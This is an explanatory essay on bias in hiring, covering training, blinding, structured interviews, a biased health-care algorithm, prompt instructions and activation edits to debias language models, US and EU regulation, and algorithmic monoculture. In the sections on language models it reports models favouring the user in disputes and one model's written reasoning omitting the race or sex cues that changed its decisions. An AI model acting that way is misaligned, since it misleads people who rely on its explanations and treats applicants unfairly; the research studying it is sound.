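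The students picked their own training sessions, and more careful students may have picked earlier ones. Sellier and colleagues therefore compared the 94 students who had trained within three days before or after the exercise, since these should be more alike. Among them the gap was larger, at 48% against 73%. Training also made students less confident, which may have led them to withdraw because that was the cautious choice. The effect was still barely significant after adjusting for confidence (*p* = 0.047). An exercise in which caution was the mistake would be a better test. PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making* also notes that this single field experiment needs replication.

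Training probably reduces some cognitive biases for a month or two, but it doesn't remove them, since most of the trained students still entered the race.

### Interventions against prejudice

Prejudice has been harder to change. In 2014 the psychologist Calvin Lai and colleagues compared 17 brief interventions in the first of two papers called *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*. Eight of them reduced people's preference for white over Black faces on the timed Implicit Association Test. Asking people to take another person's perspective or to think about equality was ineffective. None of the 17 consistently changed the preferences people stated openly.

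In the second paper, Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) checked whether the effects of the successful interventions lasted. All nine interventions worked at first, but none had a reliable effect after a delay. In one, people read a vivid story in which a white man attacks them and a Black man rescues them. Among the 5,295 students in the larger of two experiments, the story had an effect size of 0.49 immediately afterwards and 0.12 when students took the test again, about two days later on average. The second effect was small enough to be due to chance.

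One of the nine was a sham that taught people how to fake the test. It had the largest immediate effect, 1.06, so a big drop in someone's score doesn't necessarily mean that their attitudes have changed.

Even a real change in people's scores on an implicit measure may not affect how they behave. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) pooled 492 studies with 87,418 participants, most of them about relations between social groups. The procedures produced small changes in the implicit measures and generally trivial changes in behaviour, and the changes in the measures did not explain the changes in behaviour. This counts against the theory that quick associations cause discrimination and that weakening them will reduce it. It doesn't refute the theory, because the measures are noisy enough to hide a weak link. Only 3% of the samples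 went through an intensive programme of several sessions, so the studies provide little evidence about sustained efforts.

Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Prejudice Reduction*, reviewed 418 experiments, most of which measured openly stated attitudes. The average intervention reduced prejudice by 0.36 standard deviations. That would move someone who rates their warmth towards Black people at 40 out of 100 up to about 48. (The detective games' effect sizes aren't comparable, because they measure change in the same people rather than a difference between two groups.)

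The true average is probably lower. In the smallest fifth of the studies the effect was 0.61, and in the largest fifth it was 0.19, or about four points of warmth. In an experiment with two groups of 25 people, the difference between the groups must be at least 0.57 standard deviations to count as statistically significant. Journals prefer significant results, so small experiments with modest effects tend to stay unpublished. When Paluck and colleagues extended the trend to an extremely large study, the predicted effect was close to zero.

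Few rigorous experiments have tested diversity training. Paluck and colleagues found six, with an average effect of 0.30. The two largest experiments had an average effect of 0.07, and only one of the six tested the training as a company would use it.

None of this proves that prejudice is fixed, because about three-quarters of the 418 experiments tested brief, cheap interventions. Americans' average warmth towards gay people rose from 31 out of 100 in 1984 to 61 in 2016, a change of 1.09 standard deviations. Younger people replacing older ones must account for some of that rise, and no one knows how to produce a similar change in a training session.

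People can also start to behave better while their attitudes stay the same. Paluck and colleagues cite several field experiments with this result, including one in which Salma Mousa put Iraqi Christians and Muslims on the same amateur football teams. An employer may care more about how recruiters treat applicants than about how recruiters feel about them.

### Why people rarely correct themselves

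Knowing about a bias isn't enough to avoid it. Straight after training, people who had watched Morewedge's first video scored 69 out of 100 on recognising biases, while people who had played the game scored 59. Yet the video watchers' own answers were still more biased than the game players'.

People also notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot. In Boston University's *Algorithms help people see and correct their biases, study shows*, Morewedge attributes this to the different evidence people use to judge themselves and others. A manager who wonders whether he was biased searches his memory for thoughts about sex or race, finds none, and concludes that he hired on merit. When he judges a colleague, he can't inspect her thoughts, so he looks at her hires and may notice that they are all white men.

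Begüm Çeliktutan, Romain Cadario and Morewedge used this difference in *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024). According to Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?*, more than 6,000 people took part in nine experiments. In the first, participants rated how likely they were to rent Airbnb listings, each with a star rating and a host's name that sounded Black or white. The researchers then explained that race might have affected participants' ratings, showed each person a set of ratings, and asked how much bias had influenced those ratings.

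People saw more bias in ratings when they were told that an algorithm had produced them than when they were told that the ratings were their own, even when the ratings were their own in both cases. In the last experiment, people could revise the ratings, and they corrected more of the bias when they thought an algorithm had produced them. An employer could use this by training a simple algorithm on a recruiter's past decisions and showing her the results. However, the researchers had told participants which bias to look for, and a recruiter might not know.

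A recruiter who accepts that she is biased still can't forget what she has read. In 2006 Nancy Steblay and colleagues reviewed experiments with mock jurors and found that inadmissible evidence still influenced verdicts after a judge had told the jurors to ignore it. Some people avoid prejudice by choosing not to see the information at all. After German reunification, citizens of the former East Germany could read the files the secret police had kept on them. The novelist Günter Grass was among those who declined. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* (Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva, 2023) describes people who didn't want to be prejudiced against informers whose reasons they could never know.

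If the recruiter tries to compensate by adding points to minority applicants' marks, she doesn't know whether to add two or eight. She may also have missed information. An applicant's name led some Czech employers not to open the résumé at all. If it led the recruiter to skim, she missed facts that would separate the strong applicants from the weak, and adding the same number of points to everyone in the group can't replace those facts.

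### Structured interviews and separate scores

A structured interview limits how selectively an interviewer can gather information about an applicant. Every applicant gets the same questions, and the interviewer scores each answer against a scale written in advance before asking the next question. She can't stop after a good first impression or choose questions to confirm a bad one. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues re-analysed decades of research on hiring and estimated that scores from structured interviews have a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

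This is good evidence that structure makes interviews more accurate. It is weaker evidence that structure reduces prejudice, because an interviewer who dislikes an accent can still give each answer a slightly lower mark. Interviewers also have to follow the structure. At the customer service firm where AI conducted some of the interviews, the human interviewers covered fewer of the 14 required topics than the AI did.

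When several people interview an applicant, they should write down their scores before they talk. As with the three résumé raters, averaging three separate marks with a variance of 100 each brings the variance down to about 33. Now suppose the first interviewer announces her mark and the other two each move halfway towards it. Her mark then has a weight of 2/3 in the average and each of the others has a weight of 1/6, so the variance is:

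100 × (4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36) = 50

The discussion has also spread her prejudices. If only she marks women six points too low, a woman's average falls by two points when the three score separately and by four when she speaks first. If all three share the prejudice, the average falls by six points either way.

### Hiding names and faces

Blinding means keeping information from a decision-maker instead of asking her to ignore it. For example, American courts usually keep a defendant's criminal record from the jury that decides guilt, and many journals hide authors' names from reviewers. In hiring, someone has to remove the applicant's name before the recruiter sees the file. If a model has already been given the name, a developer can put the question again to a fresh copy without it.

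Hertwig and colleagues give the usual example of success, that orchestras hired more women after they began holding auditions behind a screen. The evidence is disputed. It comes mainly from a 2000 study of American orchestras by the economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse. In their raw data, women did worse in blind auditions than in open ones. Goldin and Rouse suggested that screens had encouraged weaker female musicians to apply, and when they compared the same musicians with and without a screen, women generally did better behind it. They reported that a screen raised a woman's chance of getting through certain early rounds by 50%.

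In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that the data were too noisy to support such figures. Goldin and Rouse had themselves warned of large standard errors and found the opposite effect in the semi-finals. A screen stops a jury from judging by appearance, but this study can't reliably show how much such judgements had hurt women's chances.

Hiding information can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In 2010 and 2011 the economists Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon ran a trial with the French public employment service. Employers who agreed to take part received either ordinary or anonymous résumés, chosen at random. For applicants from immigrant families or deprived areas, anonymity lowered the chance of an interview from roughly one in ten to one in twenty, while other applicants' chances rose.

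Behaghel and colleagues offer two reasons. Employers who volunteered were probably less prejudiced than average, so there was less discrimination for anonymity to prevent. These employers also seem to have made allowances for applicants whose names suggested that they may have faced discrimination. An employer might, for example, normally deduct ten points for a two-year gap in employment but deduct only four for such an applicant. If the name is missing, the applicant loses all ten.

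The effect of blinding depends on how employers were using the hidden information. In an Australian government trial published in 2017, public servants who could see names slightly favoured women and minorities when shortlisting, so hiding the names would have reduced those groups' chances. In a less rigorous comparison in the Swedish city of Gothenburg, Olof Åslund and Oskar Nordström Skans found that anonymous applications helped women and ethnic minorities reach the interview. Women also received more job offers, but minorities did not. Prejudice may have returned at the interview, where employers could see the applicants.

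### Are people harder to fix than institutions?

There is some support for the claim that a short course won't make a prejudiced recruiter fair, but much less for the claim that organisations can't be corrected. A manager can immediately hide names or require separate scores, even if recruiters won't admit that they are biased and don't want to change. However, a given procedure may not help. The French trial revealed the harm only because half of the employers kept receiving ordinary résumés, and an employer who anonymised every résumé at once might never have noticed it.

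These procedures may also fail to reach the companies that discriminate most. In the large American experiment with invented applications, discrimination was concentrated in a minority of companies. If those companies resemble the French employers who declined to take part, they are the least likely to volunteer for a procedure that would restrain them.

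## Is the bias of a model easier to correct?

An employer can train a recruiter, with modest results, or change the procedure she must follow. If a model does the screening, its developer can also change the model. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, argues that this is a large advantage. He compares two studies he helped to run, the 2004 experiment with invented résumés and a newer study of a health-care algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients.

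The résumé experiment took months of covert work before it produced any data, and it revealed an average bias but not which firms were at fault. Finding the algorithm's bias was a statistical exercise that needed no secrecy. Mullainathan's team and the manufacturer then each built a corrected prototype, but he knew of no comparable way to change hiring managers' minds.

His argument has four premises:

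1. People can measure a model's bias by querying it.
2. They can find out what causes the bias.
3. They can repair the model without losing much of what makes it useful.
4. The repair works wherever the model runs.

Mullainathan compares changing software with changing minds. The comparison leaves out changes to the procedures people follow, so it makes people look harder to correct than they are. Its premises also hold much better for some models and biases than for others.

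### When spending stands in for illness

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use an algorithm to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm computed a risk score from the diagnoses, medicines and costs in each patient's insurance claims for the previous year, but did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme and asked doctors to consider the others in the top 45%.

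Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The cause was the label the developers had trained the algorithm to predict, which was the cost of each patient's care in the coming year. They assumed that sicker patients cost more. That is true on average, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

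Suppose care costs $2,000 a year per condition for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $8,000, so an accurate prediction of costs gives them the same score. This happens even if the algorithm has no data on race, because the Black patient's past bills are also lower per condition.

An investigator who checked the algorithm only against the costs it was trained to predict would have found little wrong. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health.

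To test the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms on the same data, again without race.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
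| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the algorithm selected. This is an improvement if the programme aims to help the sickest patients. But an insurer that wants to target the largest bills would reach about a quarter less of the spending, so the change can be costly for the company that has to make it.

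The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, which covered about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Changing the label to a combination of predicted health and predicted costs reduced the difference to 7,758, a fall of 84%.

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which removing the bias raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. It used patients' actual health, which no algorithm can know in advance. The retrained algorithm in the table achieved a more realistic 26.7%. Both it and the manufacturer's new version were prototypes, so the study shows that the scores improved but not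 that patients got better care.

The study also compares the algorithm with doctors who were choosing among the same patients. Of the patients who eventually joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, so the doctors corrected little or none of the bias, even though they had more information than the score. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have given 26.9%. The doctors had no warning that the scores were biased, and some of the selection was outside their control. Still, this is better evidence for Mullainathan's claim than his comparison with hiring managers, who were doing a different job.

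### What a query can detect

A paired test can show whether race affected a particular decision by a model, but when used on recruiters, it usually shows only an average bias.

But changing a patient's recorded race would not have revealed the bias in the health-care algorithm. Race was not an input, so the score would have stayed the same. To find the bias, Obermeyer and colleagues needed the algorithm's inputs, its scores, its label and the patients' later medical records. They describe this access as rare, since companies usually keep such algorithms secret. Mullainathan compares the work to asking the algorithm what it would do with each patient, but this comparison leaves out how much information the researchers needed to judge the answers.

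Language models are easier to access, because anyone can pay to query the popular ones. But a query can reveal only the bias it tests for, so it can miss covert associations like those Hofmann et al. and Bai et al. found.

### Telling a model to ignore what it has read

The easiest way to correct a language model is to add an instruction to the prompt. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether a model can follow an instruction to ignore someone's race and sex. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, in which "yes" was always good for the person. They wrote eight versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups. A ninth version left out race and sex and called the person "they", to show what the model decided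 when it did not know either.

Christian and Mazor measured each answer in logits, which are the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit = ln(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

At 0 logits, the two answers are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 2.7. They then averaged how far each answer was from the blind one, ignoring direction.

| Instruction | Average distance from the blind answer, GPT-4.1 | Average distance from the blind answer, Qwen2.5-7B |
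|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know | 9.24 | 5.46 |

A difference of 3.85 logits multiplies or divides the odds by 47. If "yes" had a probability of 50% in the blind version, a difference of this size would raise it to 98% or lower it to 2%. But if "yes" started at 99.995% (10 logits), a fall of 3.85 would lower it only to 99.8%, and the model would still almost always answer "yes". The averages therefore don't measure how many decisions changed.

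Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones, and asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. The instructions reduced the gaps between groups in most cases, though both models still favoured Black people after every instruction. These results are compatible because an instruction that adds five logits to everyone's answer would leave the groups equal but move every answer five logits from where it would have been. Some of the instructions did make "yes" more likely in general.

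An instruction can also shift the harm to another group. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by an average of 0.67 logits. When Christian and Mazor asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and sex, it favoured women by 1.95.

In the next test, the models read the full description, then the same description without race or sex, and were asked to judge only the second. The gaps between groups were no longer detectable, but the answers still differed from those the models gave when they never saw race or sex, by 7.25 logits for GPT-4.1 and 3.81 for Qwen2.5-7B. The models could not disregard the first description while it remained in the conversation, much as jurors can't forget inadmissible evidence.

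### Asking a copy that doesn't know

Christian and Mazor also gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. If the prompt leaves out race and sex, they can't affect the copy's answer, so nobody needs to test whether the copy ignored them.

The original model may still write a bad prompt or disregard the reply. GPT-4.1 used the tool only 24% of the time when told to ignore race and gender, and almost never used it when told not to discriminate. Its prompts to the copy never stated the person's race or sex, but after the instruction to ignore them, a third of the prompts revealed the person's sex through a pronoun. Christian and Mazor therefore also tested the models with a properly blinded prompt to the copy. Both models then usually adopted the copy's answer. Their answers were closer to the blind ones than they had been with no instruction, and no group had a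 detectable advantage.

The models deferred less consistently when the information concerned the user. In a second experiment, a user described a dispute with someone such as a roommate and asked the model to take a side. The copy received both accounts but wasn't told which was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. The model was therefore still biased towards the user, though less than when it was given only an instruction.

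An employer can avoid both problems by removing the names and pronouns with ordinary software and using only the blind copy's answer. The employer can do something similar with people by passing the file to a second recruiter who hasn't seen the name. But she will have her own opinions and noise, so her answer won't show what the first recruiter would have decided without it.

Blinding a model has the same weakness as deleting the group column from a dataset, because proxies for the group remain. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give the example of a parole algorithm in a 2020 article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. Developers can remove ethnic origin, but the number of previous offences may reflect biased policing. They must either remove that too, and eventually most of the data, or keep some biased data. The health-care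 algorithm was already blind to race, so blinding could not have repaired it.

### When a repair fails outside the test

An instruction that works in a simple test may fail in ordinary use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a different race or sex, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. When the prompt contained little other detail, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

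Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B's gap between Black and white applicants grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

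The researchers couldn't find the cause. They suspected phrases about diversity in Meta's description, but the gaps were about as large without those phrases. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the racial gap in the Meta test, but it came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The developers of an algorithm that predicts costs can identify its label as the source of a bias, but a language model's answer depends on a huge number of weights and every word of the prompt, so Mullainathan's second premise often fails.

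The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex, so the bias was visible only in the paired test.

### Editing what happens inside

Karvonen and Marks also tried a repair that doesn't require knowing what causes the bias. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Information about a person's race often corresponds to a particular direction in the space these numbers define. Karvonen and Marks found this direction by running the model on texts about white and Black people and comparing the average activations, and they did the same for sex.

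They then edited the activations whenever the model read a résumé. If **v** is the list of numbers, **u** is the direction for race (with length 1), and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, the edited list is:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

The term **v** · **u** measures how far the list lies along the direction. Suppose texts about white people average 2 and texts about Black people average 6, so *b* is 4. The edit moves a résumé at 5.5 down by 1.5 and a résumé at 2.5 up by 1.5. Both end at 4, and the other information in the list stays the same. The researchers made this edit at every layer so that later layers could not easily recover the applicant's race.

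The edit reduced the gaps to less than one percentage point in most cases and less than 2.5 in all, including in the realistic prompts where warnings had failed. When anonymous résumés mentioned membership of a college's alumni group, which can indicate race, models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges such as Howard University over those from Georgetown or Emory. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction for race.

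The edit usually lowered performance only slightly. On a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B's score fell by 0.1 percentage points, but Gemma-3 12B's fell by 3.7. The edit requires access to the model's activations, so the company that developed a commercial model could make it, but an employer who rents the model can't. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white applicants and only men and women, so the edit may not protect other groups. Their prompts also had no detailed job descriptions.

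### Correcting cognitive biases the same way

Cognitive biases seem harder to remove. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four families of bias, comparing prompts that discouraged a bias with prompts that encouraged it.

| Family | Example | Effect of the discouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Choosing the first option in a list | 40.5 points better |
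| Social | Using a stereotype when the facts don't settle the answer | 5.9 points better |
| Information processing | Changing a preference when two items swap places | 1.1 points worse |
| Judgement | Anchoring, or persisting because of past costs | 4.4 points worse |

The points come from different scales, so the effect sizes can't be compared directly. But the result for judgement is consistent with the earlier experiments in which telling models to act as rational investors, or to restate the numbers in a question, did little to correct their bias.

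Huang and colleagues then edited the activations of the two models with public weights. They found a direction for each family by comparing activations under the two kinds of prompt, and subtracted a multiple of it as the model answered. With the best settings, the biased share of answers fell by between 26% and 32%.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because pushing the activations in a random direction worked nearly as well. The directions Huang and colleagues found gave a further reduction of only 1.6%. A direction for one family of bias also worked about as well on the others. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from disturbing the models' usual answers rather than removing a particular bias.

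The correction also did far more damage to one of the models. Across 25 other tests, Llama-3.3-70B lost less than one percentage point on average, while Qwen2.5-72B lost 19.0 points when the researchers corrected its judgement biases and 10.8 when they corrected its information-processing biases. Those losses are too large to justify reducing bias by less than a third.

Social and cognitive bias may differ partly because a developer usually knows what to remove in the case of race or sex. An applicant's race shouldn't affect the decision, so deleting it loses no useful information. But a number in a prompt may be an irrelevant anchor or the most important fact in the file. If the employer knows the number is irrelevant, as an applicant's previous salary might be, software can delete it. Deletion can't remove a framing effect, because a description of a medical treatment has to mention survival,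 death or both.

### How far does one repair reach?

A developer who corrects a model's weights can change every copy of it at once, whereas 1,000 recruiters would each have to be trained. This is an advantage for models, but it depends on the kind of repair.

Changing the health-care algorithm's label would improve its scores at every hospital that installed the new version and had similar patients. Mullainathan reports that many health systems accepted his team's offer of free help building an unbiased replacement, but a hospital that declined would keep the old bias. An instruction in a prompt is much less dependable because every employer adds different details. Editing activations worked on the prompts that Karvonen and Marks tried, but developers will probably need to repeat it for each new model. When Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise biased processing in one model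 and applied it to the other, it was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing.

A repair that reaches everyone can also harm many people if it goes too far. If an employer has 100 interviews to give and its model favours Black applicants by 11 points after a warning against bias, some white applicants lose interviews because of their race. The health-care programme had a fixed number of places, so its repair also took places from white patients, but those patients were healthier than the ones who replaced them. To tell these cases apart, an employer needs some measure of who deserved the place, because the disadvantaged group's share rises in both. Such a measure seldom exists for language models that score applicants.

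### Who has to look?

A developer can correct a bias only after someone has found it. The health-care manufacturer cooperated once outside researchers had shown it the problem, and Mullainathan believes it never intended to produce biased results. But the whole industry had been judging these algorithms by how well they predicted costs, so companies had little reason to look further. A company that does look may have to pay for a repair and may create evidence that people can use to sue it.

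Mullainathan thinks algorithms can reduce discrimination if there is "proper regulation", which he said the United States lacked in 2019. He wanted companies to store the data they use to build and test algorithms, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine it.

Colorado came closer to this than most places. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year, but the state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the replacement drops both requirements but still requires companies to inform people and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and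 Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it.

The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 delayed the obligations for such systems. They now apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The amendment also makes it easier to check for bias. To compare how its model treats different ethnic groups, a company needs data on people's ethnicity, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that companies now have a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias.

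Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received notice, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The law doesn't require a good result, so an employer whose audit reveals a large gap between groups can comply with this law and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. An audit can also miss disparities, as an audit of the hiring-test company pymetrics did.

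The law was still in effect in August 2026, but Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe significant gaps in its enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". A software vendor's article, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, gives some of the audit's figures. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17. The city had received only two complaints in two years.

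Employers largely decide whether the law covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important factor, or a reason to override other conclusions, including human ones. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among many, and then publish nothing. The Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), notes that the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers disclosed nothing, and that applicants often don't know a tool has screened them. Those applicants are unlikely to complain about bias.

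## What changes when one algorithm replaces many people, or advises them?

If one recruiter misjudges an applicant, she can try another employer. Suppose she applies to ten employers, and each rejects her with probability 0.5. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If they all use the same model and pass mark, the probability is 0.5.

A small bias can do more harm than a large one if many employers share it. Suppose a woman applies to ten employers whose recruiters are prejudiced against women, and each recruiter independently passes her with probability 0.3 instead of 0.5. Her chance of being rejected by all ten rises from 0.1% to 2.8%. If all ten employers instead use the same model, with a smaller bias that lowers her probability of passing from 0.5 to 0.45, her chance of being rejected by all ten rises from 50% to 55%. The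 model's bias adds five percentage points, while the recruiters' adds fewer than three. The model passes women more often on average (4.5 times in ten applications, compared with three), but most people need only one job, and the model gives some women ten passes and others none.

Researchers call this situation, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, algorithmic monoculture.

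### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a more accurate algorithm does not always improve the quality of the people hired. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm. The recruiters err independently, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

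Suppose a large pool contains one outstanding applicant. A recruiter ranks her first 50% of the time, while the algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time and second 12%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a recruiter | 37.5% | 35% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 45% | 36% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, the chance that either hires her is 72%, compared with 75% if both use recruiters. When the algorithm misreads her résumé, it usually ranks her well below second place, so the firm that chooses second also passes her over, whereas a second recruiter would assess her independently. The chance is highest, at 80%, when one firm uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter.

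Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate human recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that two competing firms will both adopt even though they would hire better people in total without it. They assume that a fresh ranking is worth having, meaning that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best applicant, the top choice in each is better on average than the runner-up. They also assume that the firm choosing second does better when its rival is less accurate.

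Under the theorem, a shared algorithm can still do better than separate recruiters. For example, one that ranked the outstanding applicant first 80% of the time would beat two recruiters. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. Even if the firms lose little, that doesn't help the applicants whom all of them reject.

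### Does a shared mistake wrong anyone?

In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued that those applicants have a complaint, but not about arbitrary treatment in itself. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but he has no duty to applicants to pursue his own interests well. He would wrong them for a different reason if he rejected them for their race, or perhaps if he broke a promise about how he would choose.

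An applicant rejected under the shoelace rule can still apply to many other places if only one employer uses it, but she can't get work at all if every employer does. Creel and Hellman argue that a harm this large needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. A rule that predicts performance has some justification, but its benefit to employers may not outweigh the harm.

This argument applies even to a model that treats groups equally on every measure, because such a model can still misjudge the same individuals everywhere. Breaking up a dominant vendor may not help, since rival companies' models can learn the same mistakes from the same data. Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness instead. Suppose two models each find nine of the ten best applicants, but one misses Juan and the other misses Alice. If employers pick one of these models at random for each decision, they lose no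 accuracy, and neither Juan nor Alice is likely to be rejected everywhere.

Noise in recruiters' judgements has the same benefit. It makes each recruiter less accurate, but gives a good applicant who fails once a real chance of passing elsewhere. But deliberately choosing between models at random loses little accuracy only when the models are about equally good. If one is clearly better, using the others means rejecting more good applicants in total.

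### The pymetrics study

Creel and other researchers later studied a real vendor's decisions in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). They obtained data from pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

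Pymetrics had at least 50 of a client's employees play the games, then trained a model for that client to tell their play apart from that of random people in its database. The models recommended about 58% of applicants on average. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because an employer with about 2,400 applications for a position is unlikely to look at the ones the model didn't recommend.

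The researchers found no adverse impact when they pooled all the positions. The models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. They then examined each position for which at least 30 applicants had stated their race. The researchers counted adverse impact only if a position failed the four-fifths test and the difference was statistically significant after allowing for the number of positions tested.

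| Group | Positions examined | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 0.5% | 0.8% |

If the models for those positions had recommended applications from every group at the highest group's rate, they would have recommended about 11,500 more from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people. Pooling hid these gaps, just as averaging over occupations hid language models' preferences for men in some jobs and women in others.

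The games contained no names or other obvious signs of race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. One possible reason it didn't fully succeed is that a model can be balanced on the people used to build it but not on those who later apply.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, the researchers write that these tools increase racial bias. The data don't show an increase, because nobody knows how human screeners would have treated the same applicants. In Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment with invented résumés, employers discriminated against distinctively Black names for 7% of positions. That figure isn't comparable with the hiring tools' rate of adverse impact, which can also reflect real differences in how people played the games. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on whether the games predict performance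 at work, so they can't say how much of the adverse impact an employer could justify.

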